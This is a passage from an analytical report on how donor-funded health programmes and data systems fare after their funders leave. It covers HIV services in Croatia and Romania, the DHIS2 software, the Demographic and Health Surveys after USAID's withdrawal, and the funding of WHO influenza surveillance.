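### Croatia, Romania and the choice of what to keep

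Salaries and notice periods matter less if a government doesn't want the service. The Global Fund, an international funder of work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, supported HIV programmes in both Croatia and Romania. After it left, HIV testing expanded in Croatia, but prevention work for the people most at risk collapsed in Romania.

The Global Fund supported Croatian charities from 2003 to 2006, according to UNDP, the United Nations development agency. A US embassy cable from August 2006, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2006), describes health officials scrambling for money to keep testing, treatment and education going. Croatia had become too rich to apply again. Yet Huffstetler and colleagues report that ten years after the last Global Fund project ended, the country had kept its gains, and the average number of people tested for HIV had almost doubled.

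Part of the explanation is that several Croatian public bodies each took over some of the work, as Jovovic's presentation *Transition from donor funding* describes. Public health institutes received money directly for testing and counselling, and the national health insurer paid for hospital support for people with HIV. From 2010 the health ministry invited charities to bid every three years for work such as needle exchange. These domestic project grants worked less well and had some of the same problems as the foreign grant they replaced. There was usually a gap between funding rounds, and most of the programmes stopped in the meantime.

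In Romania, needle exchange and other services that protect people who inject drugs depended heavily on the Global Fund and collapsed after it left. Huffstetler and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of money and a lack of political will, and they link it to a rise in HIV infections. They suggest that discrimination against the people who used these services made the government less willing to pay. They give no infection figures for Romania, so the size of the increase is unclear, and other changes, such as a shift to drugs that people inject more often, can also raise infections. It is still quite plausible that losing access to clean needles made things worse.

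Case counts alone wouldn't settle the comparison. Croatia's 2016 report to UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, recorded 116 new cases of HIV or AIDS in 2015, the highest number in five years and well above the average of 89. More testing finds more cases, so the rise is compatible with a programme that was working well.

Albania shows that the same government can handle one donor's exit well and another's badly. When Gavi, the international vaccine fund, ended its support, Albania gave vaccines their own line in the national budget, had no shortages and introduced new vaccines. But HIV prevention for high-risk groups collapsed after the Global Fund left. The government could protect a programme when it chose to, and vaccines for children are much more popular with voters than services for people who inject drugs.

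Monitoring seems especially easy to lose, since hardly anyone complains about a missed survey the way patients do when a clinic runs out of drugs. Jovovic says HIV surveillance suffered most in Croatia, where it had to rely on sporadic grants from other donors. Croatia's public health institute kept counting reported cases, as it had since 1985, so the loss probably fell on extra work such as surveys of people at risk. Albania's monitoring of its HIV programmes also weakened for lack of money. In Botswana, PEPFAR had paid nearly 150 planning and information staff inside the health ministry, and the government struggled to fill their posts when the funding shrank. An evaluation of a large HIV treatment network in Nigeria, cited by Chiliza and colleagues, suggests that even monitoring of individual patients is at risk. After PEPFAR changed its funding, access to tests of the amount of virus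 in patients' blood fell from 92% to 64%, and systems for tracing patients fell from 100% to 44%.

### The failures that nobody counted

One estimate of the proportion of programmes that survive a donor's exit comes from Ilesanmi and Afolabi (2022), *Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa*. They searched for studies published from 2015 to 2021, found 4,876 articles and kept nine. In seven of the nine (78%), they judged that the project had outlasted its funding.

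This figure is close to worthless as a survival rate. Two of the seven successes, a clinic mentoring scheme in Zambia and a food project in South Africa, were assessed in the same year they ended. Another was a set of interviews about how charities help projects to last in one Nigerian state, and it named no particular project. By contrast, a Ugandan water and sanitation project was followed up about ten years after its funding ended, by which time one district had gone from 21 boreholes to 320. That result is impressive, but it is hardly comparable with that of a food project that had only just finished. With nine studies, a different verdict on one would also move the rate by 11 percentage points.

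A more basic problem is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be studied. A project that closes often loses its staff, its records and anyone with a reason to write about it. *When donor funding ends* (Jaouni, Lachman and Hassan, 2026) describes how Jordan's health accreditation council kept operating after USAID abruptly stopped paying for three of its initiatives. Two of the three authors work for the council. Their account is candid about the disruption, but they probably wouldn't have written it if the council had closed.

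The same bias can affect careful studies. Ozawa and colleagues could not include every Avahan programme from the first survey in the second, because one had closed, others had split or merged, and ten had delayed their handover. Since only one had closed, the exclusions probably didn't change the findings much. But the coverage results came only from programmes with data from before and after the handover, and a programme in trouble is likely to keep worse records.

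Huffstetler and colleagues screened 11,236 publications on donor exits from middle-income countries and kept 89. Of these, 74% had not been peer reviewed, and donors, who have reasons to publish good news, wrote many of them. Only six (7%) reported effects on people's health. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies and took their results as accurate.

The bias can also favour failure. Huffstetler and colleagues based their account of the collapse of HIV prevention in Romania, Serbia and Albania on case studies from the Eurasian Harm Reduction Network, which promotes these services. In Serbia, more than 50 charities lost around 90% of their funding after the Global Fund left in 2014, and their allies were likely to document it. A handover that went tolerably well has no such advocates and may never get a case study. So the published record probably includes too many triumphs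 and too many disasters, in unknown proportions.

More pessimistic figures have the same weakness. Chiliza and colleagues repeat an estimate that at least 40% to 50% of social programmes collapse within a year of losing their funding, citing one study from 1994 and another from 2008. Anyone could choose between this estimate and the African figure of 78% to suit their argument, but the two differ partly because they count different things. Avahan succeeded if judged by whether peer educators were still reaching people after six months, but largely failed if judged by whether local groups still had flexible budgets. The result also depends on when a programme is assessed. In Uganda's eastern districts, an observer would have recorded a lost programme in 2019 and a donor-funded one again in 2021.

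A real survival rate would require a list of projects made before anyone knew which would last, a single definition of survival, and a check on every project after the same number of years. But Chiliza and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of development projects get any evaluation after donor funding ends.

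## DHIS2, health information software run by ministries

DHIS2 is free, open-source software that health ministries use to collect and analyse clinic figures, such as births, vaccinations and malaria cases. Uganda's mTrac feeds into it. Donors have supported DHIS2 and its predecessor since the 1990s, so its record is far longer than the six months for which researchers tracked Avahan's services. Its history can help explain how a donor-funded tool survives, but because of survivorship bias, it can't be used to estimate how often such tools survive.

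### From Cape Town to Oslo

After apartheid ended in 1994, South Africa's new government wanted local districts to manage health services, and the districts needed reliable figures. Researchers from two universities in Cape Town and a doctoral student from the University of Oslo set up the Health Information Systems Programme, or HISP, to help. Two programmers wrote the first version of its software, DHIS, on top of Microsoft's Access database. After trials in three districts, the project covered the whole Western Cape by 1998, and by 2001 the national health department had adopted DHIS for every district in the country. *The Dynamics of a Global Health Information Systems Research and Implementation Project* (Adu-Gyamfi, Nielsen and Sæbø, 2019) is a history of the programme by insiders.

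Few of Uganda's mobile health pilots got that far. DHIS had the advantage of fitting a reform the government was already carrying out, and the project trained nearly 2,000 health workers.

The first version was hard to maintain because each clinic had its own copy, and a large team had to travel to update the copies and clear them of viruses. In 2005 the University of Oslo started work on DHIS2, which runs over the web. Master's and doctoral students wrote and piloted the early versions, and in 2006 the Indian state of Kerala became the first to use it.

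Sierra Leone then tried putting a server in each district. *Where things are* (Jolliffe, 2012), a set of slides by an Oslo informatics specialist, describes frequent power cuts and a constant struggle to keep 14 local networks consistent with one another. Kenya put everything on one central server instead, and Ghana, Uganda and Rwanda did much the same. The software's survival had required replacing both the original program and the way countries ran it.

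PATH's outside evaluation for the Norwegian aid agency Norad (2011) counted nearly 20 active DHIS2 installations. More than 75 low- and middle-income countries now use DHIS2 as their national health information system, according to the HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028*. DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a higher figure of 133 countries, which must include smaller installations and uses outside health.

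### Shared code and separate installations

The HISP Centre at the University of Oslo maintains the code that every country shares. Its staff fix bugs, patch security holes, write documentation and publish new versions on a regular schedule. Each ministry runs its own installation, decides what to collect and owns the data.

Twenty-four local HISP groups, all independent non-profits, help ministries set up the software and train people to use it. They answer routine questions and pass harder ones to Oslo. Most of their leaders did doctoral research there. Regional hubs in Africa and Asia coordinate projects that involve several groups.

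The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, as do the licences of open-source AI evaluation software such as Inspect. If the Oslo team closed, a ministry could legally keep using its version. But somebody would still have to find and fix new security holes, and probably few ministries could do that alone.

Sharing the code makes improvements cheap. PEPFAR began paying in 2015 for features its own reporting system needed, and every other user got them free. The drawback is that users can benefit without paying. High-income countries increasingly use DHIS2 to track disease, but they usually hire firms outside the HISP network, and their purchasing rules make it hard to contribute to free software. The HISP Centre says their use has brought it little money.

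The local groups are also less secure than the software. Gavi and the Global Fund, which both pay for DHIS2 work, commissioned *Review of the Health Information Systems Programme (HISP) Model for Supporting Countries* (Chaney, 2023). The review draws on interviews with 26 people and workshops with 118 more in Bangladesh, Mali and Uganda. Participants praised the groups' local knowledge and long relationships with ministries, but also described uneven skills, unclear lines of accountability, short contracts and a constant search for new business. The review did not try to verify these opinions. They still suggest that the groups meant to free ministries from donors' project cycles depend on those cycles themselves.

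### Who pays for what

Norad has supported the programme since 1994, and its grants gradually became core funding for professional developers. Norad's latest agreement provides about $10 million for 2024 to 2028, or roughly $2 million a year, according to DHIS2's *Norad and HISP continue decades-long collaboration with new 5-year agreement* (2024).

Other funders joined later, according to DHIS2's *Our Partners*. The Global Fund and PEPFAR committed to DHIS2 in 2013, followed by UNICEF, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Gates Foundation and Gavi. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, announced two grants for core development and for work on climate and health. The University of Oslo lists £14.5 million from Wellcome for the climate work.

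Much of this money came with conditions. As of 2019, Norad paid for management, software development and help for countries, but the Global Fund's money could go only to services in countries, and PEPFAR's went to its own reporting needs.

The published totals don't show the core team's budget separately. The HISP Centre says that partners have invested almost $130 million in the platform since 2010, an average of $8 million to $9 million a year. Its *HISP Strategy* gives a combined investment of more than $21 million for 2022, but that includes installing and using the software in countries, and emergency Covid money was still raising budgets that year.

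Ministries pay no licence fee, but a national system needs servers, internet connections, training and technical staff. The share of these costs that governments cover varies widely. Sri Lanka's Family Health Bureau says the government pays the full cost of its DHIS2 systems for maternal and child health. Guinea's disease surveillance system relies on donors even for routine costs, according to *Implementation of DHIS2 for Disease Surveillance in Guinea*.

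It can be hard to tell who ultimately pays. Chaney notes that when a government hires a local HISP group, the money may come from a donor's grant to that government. DHIS2's *New report highlights urgent need to rebuild and sustain health data systems* (2025) reports that the campaign group Open Data Watch has urged governments to create permanent posts for this work and a dedicated budget line for running systems such as DHIS2. Many governments presumably lack both.

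### Kenya's search for a server

Kenya's health ministry moved its system several times, which makes the country a good test of what local ownership means in practice. *Cloud Computing as a Catalyst for Integrated Health Information Systems in Developing Countries* (Manya, Nielsen and Pundo, 2016) describes the moves. The lead researcher belonged to the HISP team and worked on the system for the ministry, so this too is an insider's account, but it is frank about what went wrong.

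Before DHIS2, district offices sent files to the ministry over the internet, and the results were unreliable. At one annual review, a senior district medical officer disputed the figures the ministry presented. The immunisation, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, which had plenty of donor money, set up their own reporting systems. The ministry adopted DHIS2 in 2010, partly to bring the figures back together.

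The ministry planned to run the software at its headquarters, but the server room there was dark and dusty, with no backup power and an internet connection that barely worked. So the ministry rented space in London from Linode, a commercial hosting company, and staff in Oslo managed the server. The system reached the whole country within a year. Clinics still filled in paper forms and sent them by road to local offices, where staff typed them in.

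Everyone regarded keeping DHIS2 in London as temporary. In 2012 the government opened a data centre at the ministry, which a senior official called its biggest investment in information technology to date. But DHIS2 stayed in London because the centre lacked staff and a dedicated internet connection.

Some officials disliked storing national health data abroad and kept asking, "where is our data?" The ministry tried its data centre again, but the centre was too slow. Later in 2012 the ministry moved the system to servers run by Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company. Those servers could not keep up with the growing database, and in 2013 the system moved abroad again, to the American company Digital Ocean.

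At the time of the study, USAID was paying for hosting through a Kenyan charity. Four IT officers at the charity had learned to run the database, and they trained selected ministry staff on the job. Hosting cost less than $500 a month, which a national government should be able to afford. The skilled staff were harder to replace than the money, because the ministry's normal staffing did not include IT specialists.

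Kenya's ministry therefore owned the data and was responsible for keeping the system running, while an American agency paid for the servers and a charity employed most of the experts. Jolliffe had warned about this kind of dependence in 2012, when ministries in Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda had yet to take full control of their servers. He thought all three countries were running large risks without managing them adequately.

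The rented servers had one unexpected benefit. During the study period, Kenya transferred responsibility for health services to 47 county governments, which could easily have fragmented the national data. Because the data were already in one place online, officials did not have to request them from each county. *Maturity assessment of KenyaEMR* reports that Kenya has since created a Digital Health Agency, under a 2023 law, to oversee digital health. This makes official responsibility for the work clearer, though a legal duty doesn't guarantee a budget.

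### What the American cuts did

The core team was already shrinking before the United States cut its aid in early 2025. The HISP Centre's funding began to fall in late 2024, after the Covid peak, and the centre reduced its core staff by 15%. The American cuts made its position worse but did not cause the whole reduction.

The damage in each country depended heavily on who owned and staffed its systems. PEPFAR's global HIV database, DATIM, ran on DHIS2 and collected results from more than 50 countries. It went offline almost overnight, according to DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025). Some national technical teams lost their funding from American agencies and stopped work. In some places, tuberculosis data entry stopped because US projects had paid the staff who did it. Kenya's health ministry suddenly lost access to its national electronic medical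 records, which are separate from its DHIS2 figures.

Yet the HISP network told the Oslo team that all the national DHIS2 systems were still online and that routine reporting continued, with some disruptions. An earlier survey by the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of health organisations, found that only a third of the systems described in its 79 responses, from 37 countries, were fully operational. But 90% of the respondents worked outside government, so they may mostly have been describing donors' own projects.

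The two surveys are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that government systems held up better than project systems, though how much better is uncertain. The Oslo survey was informal, and its organisers published it while promoting the strength of their own model. The published account also gives no reporting rates from before and after the cuts, so fewer clinics may have been sending in figures even where systems stayed online.

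Seven more countries launched national DHIS2 health systems in 2025. This growth adds to the work of a smaller core team, and the HISP Centre warned that the budget cuts it expected would make the platform less stable. At a funders' meeting in Oslo that September, participants agreed that DHIS2 was essential and called for long-term support. DHIS2's account of the meeting (2025) mentions no new pledges and names no US government agency among the participants. The centre's 2026–2028 strategy still lists the CDC among its health donors, but not PEPFAR.

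Other health software fared worse. OpenLMIS, an open-source program for tracking medical supplies, lost its main donor support and passed to a for-profit company. Medexis, another supply system, also lost its funding. The HISP Centre sees their difficulties as an opportunity for DHIS2, so it has some interest in describing the two systems as failures.

### Why it has lasted

DATIM used the same software as the ministries and drew on the same Oslo developers, but it existed to serve an American programme and stopped when that programme's funding ended. The ministries' systems continued because governments still needed figures to plan vaccinations, buy medicines and spot outbreaks. This is good evidence that having an owner who uses the data matters more to a system's survival than the quality of its code.

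Donors are part of that demand, however. Gavi and the Global Fund support DHIS2 partly because they need reports on their own programmes, and a ministry that wants their grants has a reason to keep producing those reports. An Oslo developer told Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues that donors are interested in DHIS2 largely because health ministries have adopted it. If so, ministries and donors have each given the other a reason to stay with the system, and a long fall in aid would test whether ministries value it enough to pay for it alone.

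The University of Oslo gave DHIS2 an employer that expected to exist in 30 years, which most donor projects lack. The university also had its own reasons to persist, because DHIS2 gave its researchers places to work and its students subjects for their degrees. By 2019 the programme had produced 55 PhDs and more than 500 master's graduates from the countries involved, and many of them became the experts those countries now rely on. A software company judging DHIS2 by its profits would probably have given up during the early years.

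But the university has not replaced the donors' funding. It pays for some academics' time and made the programme a "centre" in 2022, yet the core team still lost 15% of its staff when grants fell. A university host can more easily keep a programme together between grants than pay 30 professional developers.

Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues describe a programme that survived by constantly looking for the next grant. When a country project failed or its money ran out, HISP started others elsewhere. This kept the shared code alive, but the survival of DHIS2 as a whole can hide failures in particular countries. Norad's steady support made the strategy less risky because it paid for the core while other funders came and went. Its $2 million a year is small beside the 2022 total, but money for running costs is hard to get from anyone else.

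The DHIS2 team argues that having many funders spreads the risk, because others can cover a shortfall if one withdraws. This works less well when health aid falls everywhere, as it did after Covid, than when a single donor pulls out. American cuts can also reduce the budgets of Gavi and the Global Fund.

The HISP Centre proposes a voluntary "shared service fee", which organisations would include in the budget of any project that uses DHIS2. The centre wants the fee and other paid services to cover 25% of core software development costs by 2027. It designed the fee in discussion with the Global Fund and Gavi, which might add it to their grants to countries. Ministries would then see what the shared code costs, but much of the money would still come from the same donors. Richer countries could bring in new money, since their purchasing departments can approve a standard fee more easily than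 a donation, but they will also be free to refuse the fee and keep using the software.

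## The Demographic and Health Surveys after their main funder withdrew

DHIS2 mostly records what happens in clinics, so its figures miss people who never visit one. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) reach these people by sending interviewers to a sample of homes across a country. *When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DHS programme, which also studies malaria and health facilities, has carried out 452 surveys in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984. Its main funder, USAID, withdrew abruptly in early 2025, with none of the preparation that went into the Avahan handover.

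The programme began as a continuation and expansion of the World Fertility Survey, according to Bordelon in *Good News*. By 2025 it had run for four decades.

### What the surveys measure

Countries aim to repeat the survey about every five years. Interviewers ask about contraception, vaccinations, schooling and water supply, and they weigh and measure children and adults. They also ask women about every child they have had, including those who died. Their answers provide an estimate of child mortality in places where many deaths go unregistered.

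A national statistics office or another government agency leads each survey, and the country owns the data. ICF, an American consulting company, ran the central programme for USAID. Its staff maintained standard questionnaires, advised on each survey, converted the results into a common format and published them in a free archive. Registered researchers could download the anonymised answers of individual households.

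When surveys ask the same questions each time and in each country, a government can see not only how many of its children are malnourished, but also whether the problem is getting better and whether neighbouring countries are doing better. In Nepal, the government opened birthing centres with trained attendants after the 2016 survey found that many women were dying in pregnancy and childbirth.

The poorest countries depend on the surveys most. The surveys supplied 16% of the data on deaths of children under five in the UN's 2024 population estimates, but 57% for the least developed countries. For adult deaths, the shares were 9% and 48%. John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division, gave these figures at a conference session described in PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

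PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025), the record of an emergency meeting, cites UN agencies as reporting that 70% of data points come from the surveys, but does not make clear which data points. A later UN assessment found that 39 indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, use the surveys to some degree. The share reached 70% only for the two most dependent indicators, which cover contraceptive use and sexual violence.

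### Many funders for the surveys, one for the core

USAID was the main funder, but roughly half of the programme's money came from other donors and the countries themselves. The total cost was about $500 million over five years, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Ends Global Health Research Program* (2025). *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2018 and 2024 other funders added $1.46 to a survey for every dollar from USAID.

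But money from other sources went largely to surveys in particular countries. The archive that served all the surveys had one funder and one operator. About 20% of USAID's money paid for such core work. If that share held for the last contract, worth $237 million for 2024 to 2029, the core work cost $9 million to $10 million a year. Another donor could have afforded that, but none had a reason to offer while USAID was paying.

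USAID had funded the programme through a series of contracts, and ICF had managed it for decades. The US government could end the contract whenever it chose, even if this long history made the programme look permanent. AI safety work also relies heavily on one donor, though a private one.

### How the programme stopped

In late January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid, and ICF received an order to stop work. Its staff could no longer approve new users of the archive. ICF put all but 11 of the programme's 80 staff on unpaid leave and ended its relationships with contractors.

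The US government terminated the contract on 24 February, and the programme's managers learned of it the next day in an email that described the termination as "for the convenience of the U.S. Government". The contract was one of thousands cancelled, which together made up nearly half the value of USAID's multiyear awards, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Some accounts date the programme's end to January, presumably because the work had already stopped by then.

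Surveys were in progress in 25 countries. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, puts the total at about 60, including surveys still being planned. What happened to each survey depended on how far it had got and who else was paying. ICF kept working with six countries, including Ethiopia and Zambia, that had money from other donors for its help. In Nigeria, fieldworkers had finished a survey with extra questions on why women die in pregnancy and childbirth, but nobody had published the full results. South Africa was preparing its first survey in a decade, with fieldwork due in 2026. Its representative at PRB's meeting in May 2025 expected to miss that date without urgent help.

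ICF kept the archive's website running, and existing users could still download data they already had permission to use. But new users could not register, and ICF added no new datasets. Some researchers began passing files to one another. Abdel Ghany and colleagues sympathise with their motives but point out that this broke the terms of use and made errors harder to trace and correct. The Data Rescue Project, a volunteer effort to save public data, copied the published estimates and the mapping data, but these could not replace the household records.

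ICF also had to negotiate with USAID over the conditions for keeping the archive open with money from other funders. USAID had stopped paying for the archive but still had a say in what happened to it.

### The rescue and its limits

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million for 35 months, ending in June 2028. A third of this came from the office of the foundation's chief executive, which suggests that the foundation thought the problem was urgent. Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Together the grants provide about $15 million a year, less than a third of the annual value of the cancelled contract.

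The money pays for the website, the archive and the main data tools, and for finishing some surveys and starting others in fewer than 15 priority countries. ICF reopened registration and resumed publishing data. In the letter *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, Short Fabic (2026) reports that six surveys had come out in the previous six months and another 15 were under way. More than 15,000 datasets were available, and 5,677 people downloaded data in the first three months of 2026. The letter appeared in October 2026, but its figures date from the spring. Short Fabic works for ICF, which has an interest in reporting a recovery, but anyone can check whether the datasets are available. She also said openly at the conference in May that funding was slowing and gaps remained.

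The data, questionnaires and analysis code therefore survived, but much of the central expertise was lost. ICF runs the programme with a much smaller staff, and Abdel Ghany lists training, methodological research and technical support outside the priority countries among the work that has ended. Partnerships with research institutes in Malawi and Cameroon, which could have moved some of the expertise to Africa, ended too. A Gates Foundation representative acknowledged that the rescue had not yet dealt with questionnaire updates or surveys of health facilities. Old questionnaires remain usable for a while, but they need revising as new vaccines and treatments arrive.

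ICF hopes that AI tools can replace some of the lost help. One tool drafts a survey's final report from its tables, and in a test on Lesotho's survey, the draft was 86% accurate compared with the published version. This could save countries a lot of time, but one test is limited evidence, and drafting the report is probably easier than designing a sample or noticing that an interviewer has made up answers.

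The withdrawal has also affected the regular timetable. Nepal had planned a health facility survey for 2026 and a household survey for 2027 as part of its five-year cycle. *Navigating Uncertainty*, an article on the future of the two surveys, reports that losing USAID's money and technical help disrupted preparations for both. The Gates grant is shorter than the usual interval between surveys, so it can't restore such a timetable for long.

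Nobody has yet taken responsibility for running the programme after June 2028. The foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors. ICF says it intends to remain custodian of the archive, and in May 2026 it invited other organisations to host backup copies, but Abdel Ghany questions whether ICF has the legal right to arrange this. A UN task force plans to present long-term proposals in March 2027. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on Household Surveys' *Securing the future of demographic and health data* says these will include a mechanism for coordinated financing. If governments and donors accept the proposals, they will have about 15 months to carry them out before the grant ends.

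### The cost of a break in the series

When a country misses a survey, it becomes harder to tell how conditions changed between the surveys before and after it. Suppose a country measured vaccination in 2021, missed its 2026 survey and found lower coverage in 2031. Officials could not tell whether the fall began before or after the aid cuts, or whether coverage had collapsed and then partly recovered. Khaki and colleagues note the irony that ending the surveys also makes it much harder to measure how the American cuts affected people's health.

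Later surveys can fill part of the gap. Women interviewed in 2031 can still report children who were born or died in 2026, although some will misremember dates. But later surveys cannot recover what children weighed in 2026. The loss is worst where surveys were already rare. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had no national survey of this kind between 2013–14 and 2023–24. The complete data from the later survey were still unpublished when the programme stopped, although ICF did send the government the nearly final files.

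Survey results can also become harder to compare even if the surveys continue. People at PRB's meeting suggested saving money with smaller samples, fewer questions and no blood tests or other physical measurements. These cuts are reasonable, and many participants preferred a short, reliable survey to a long, poor one. But smaller samples make modest changes harder to detect, and if each country rewrites the questions, apparent differences between countries may come from the wording.

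### Whether national ownership helped

Countries had limited protection when the main funder withdrew, even though in theory they already owned the most important parts of the surveys. They held the legal rights to the data, and their own agencies ran the fieldwork.

Khaki and colleagues say that ministries or statistics offices had their old datasets but no guarantee of safe storage and access. A year later, ICF was still contacting countries to make sure they had their own data and could use them without the archive. Some governments had therefore owned data for years without a reliable way to use them on their own.

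Fieldwork had a similar weakness, because government agencies had relied on outside specialists for some of the hardest work. The agencies still knew how to run a survey, and several asked ICF whether they could pay to finish theirs. The UN task force's *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) includes answers from 31 statistics offices in countries that had taken part in the DHS programme since 2015. Of these offices, 35% had lost, or expected to lose, access to outside experts and training.

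Paying for their own surveys seems to have protected countries better than running them. PRB reports that countries that had never relied on USAID's money continued without interruption. India had taken over nearly all the financing of its surveys before the cuts. Mexico has run its own survey since 1987. Its data are not in the common format, but its main results can still be compared with those of other countries.

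In the task force's assessment, more than half of the 31 offices in the programme reported or expected money problems and delays, compared with 30% to 35% of 20 offices that had run similar surveys outside it. This is only rough evidence for the benefits of independence, because the two groups differ in wealth. Thirteen of the 20 offices outside the programme were in upper-middle-income countries, compared with seven of the 31 inside it. The offices in the programme had also struggled before 2025, when 39% had money problems and 42% had delays, not far above the figures for the outside group. The American withdrawal therefore probably made things worse, but it doesn't account for all the difficulties. Only about half of the offices the task force contacted replied, which is another reason for caution.

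National budgets are also unreliable. Of the responding offices, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, and 71% of those reported cuts by their own governments. Every low-income country that replied had lost funding. If each country has to pay for its own surveys, the countries with the weakest death records may be the first to stop.

UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys are a useful comparison because they cover many of the same subjects and governments also carry them out. But UNICEF is a permanent UN agency with many donors and its own staff, so the end of one American contract could not close the programme. In February 2026 Abdel Ghany and colleagues still counted UNICEF's surveys among the sources that could fill gaps left by the DHS, though not replace it. This supports the view that the DHS's weak point was its reliance on a contractor with one main funder, but only modestly,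 since UNICEF also depends on voluntary contributions and the task force lists UNICEF-supported programmes among those that the funding cuts interrupted. A count of the UNICEF surveys that governments planned and completed before and after 2025 would be a much better test of whether a permanent owner keeps a survey series going, since the owner could survive even if the surveys stopped.

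## Influenza surveillance paid for by governments and vaccine makers

The Demographic and Health Surveys lost much of their central staff because they relied on one funder for the core work. The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), a network of laboratories that tracks flu viruses around the world, is about 30 years older and has many funders. Governments pay for most of the laboratory work. Since 2012, vaccine makers and other companies that use the network have also paid the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates it. They now contribute $28 million a year.

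### From a swab to a vaccine

The WHO dates the network to a 1952 meeting of its influenza experts, after which 21 laboratories, mostly in Europe and North America, began working with a centre in London. By January 2022 the network had 148 national influenza centres, according to *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework*.

A national centre is a laboratory that a government chooses and the WHO recognises. It tests swabs from patients and sends some of the viruses to a WHO collaborating centre, a larger laboratory with worldwide duties. The WHO lists seven collaborating centres, including one in Melbourne. Staff there sequence each virus's genes and check whether antibodies from ferrets infected with an older strain still recognise the new one. If they don't, the existing vaccine will probably protect people poorly. The centres then prepare viruses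 that grow well enough for mass production. Four regulatory laboratories supply the materials that manufacturers use to measure a vaccine's strength.

Flu viruses change so quickly that last year's vaccine may not match this year's strains. The WHO therefore brings experts together each February to recommend vaccine strains for the northern winter, and each September for the southern one. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses, so the WHO can't easily delay the meetings. National regulators make the final choice and usually follow the WHO's advice.

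Richer governments also help poorer ones take part. *United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention support for influenza surveillance* reports that the CDC funded 70 countries between 2013 and 2021. Of the 40 agreements it was funding in 2021, 29 had run for more than ten years, far longer than a typical project grant. But among 34 countries with ten years of funding, the median award fell from $300,000 in 2013 to $50,000 in 2021. Their governments may have taken over the costs, or the laboratories may have been operating on less money.

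### Why a recurring decision helps

If the laboratories stopped sending viruses, the next vaccine meeting would have too little data to recommend strains, and manufacturers would have to guess which ones to put into a product worth billions of dollars a year. The damage would be obvious within months, whereas a missed household survey may cause no trouble for anyone in power for years. A health official defending a flu laboratory's budget can also say which decision depends on the laboratory's work and when the next meeting is.

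This explanation for why the network has lasted is hard to prove, because national flu laboratories also diagnose outbreaks at home, and governments would probably pay for some of them anyway. But it fits what happened to DHIS2, where the systems that ministries needed for their own planning stayed online while an American reporting system went offline.

The vaccine decision mainly gives those who make or buy the vaccine a reason to support the network. A country that supplies viruses but can't afford the vaccine has much less reason to care whether the meeting goes well, and in 2007 one such country stopped cooperating.

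### Indonesia's refusal and the agreement of 2011

H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, re-emerged in 2003 and spread across Asia. *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes the surveillance network at that time as largely informal and based on trust. The laboratories understood how it worked, but many governments had never examined it until the threat of a pandemic led them to ask whether it was fair.

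Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, withheld its samples from the WHO's centres. *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, by the campaign network People's Health Movement, sets out the grievance. Countries gave their viruses to WHO laboratories, which passed vaccine strains on to manufacturers, and the countries got nothing in return. Often they couldn't get the vaccines either, because there were too few or they cost too much. The complaint was reasonable, but withholding samples was dangerous for everyone, Indonesians included, because it made it harder to see whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. The seasonal vaccine meetings went ahead as usual during the dispute.

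All of WHO's member countries adopted the *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) as a resolution rather than a treaty, after four years of negotiation. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies agreed to give something in return.

Vaccine and antiviral makers provide part of their contribution as medicine. A maker that receives these viruses signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two of six commitments. It can, for instance, promise to donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. The WHO can negotiate these percentages between 5% and 20%. Third World Network reported that when countries later discussed a review of the Framework, Thailand called the secured supply an achievement but said it was far below what a pandemic would require.

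### The cash contribution

The companies also pay an annual cash "partnership contribution". The Framework set the total at half the network's running costs, which it put at about $56.5 million for 2010. Half of that is $28.25 million, and WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still gives the annual total as $28 million.

The Framework uses the network's running costs only to set the amount companies pay, which is half of those costs. The money goes towards preparing for a pandemic, especially in countries with weak laboratories. The collaborating centres, which analyse the viruses, must carry out their duties under the Framework using only government or other non-commercial money. If the companies stopped paying, these centres could continue, but poorer countries would lose help with their laboratories.

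To find out who should pay, the WHO sends a questionnaire each year to past contributors, flu researchers and all recorded recipients of the viruses. The WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) counts an organisation as a contributor if, at any time in the past 15 years, it made flu vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and used the network. Use includes receiving viruses, laboratory services, or information such as gene sequences and reports from the vaccine meetings. Almost every flu vaccine maker has used at least one of these.

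Agreeing on how to divide the payments among companies took longer than agreeing on the total. In October 2012 the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, suggested a formula based on sales of vaccines from the previous pandemic, seasonal vaccines and pre-pandemic vaccines, according to IP-Watch's *At WHO pharma suggests payment plan for influenza virus use* (2012). The parties had not settled on a method by the end of the year, so companies made their first payments according to market share. IP-Watch's *WHO plan for pandemic flu proceeds with questions* (2013) reports that Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, said industry had offered to pay first and work out the method later, and that she followed advice to accept. The WHO issued detailed rules in May 2013.

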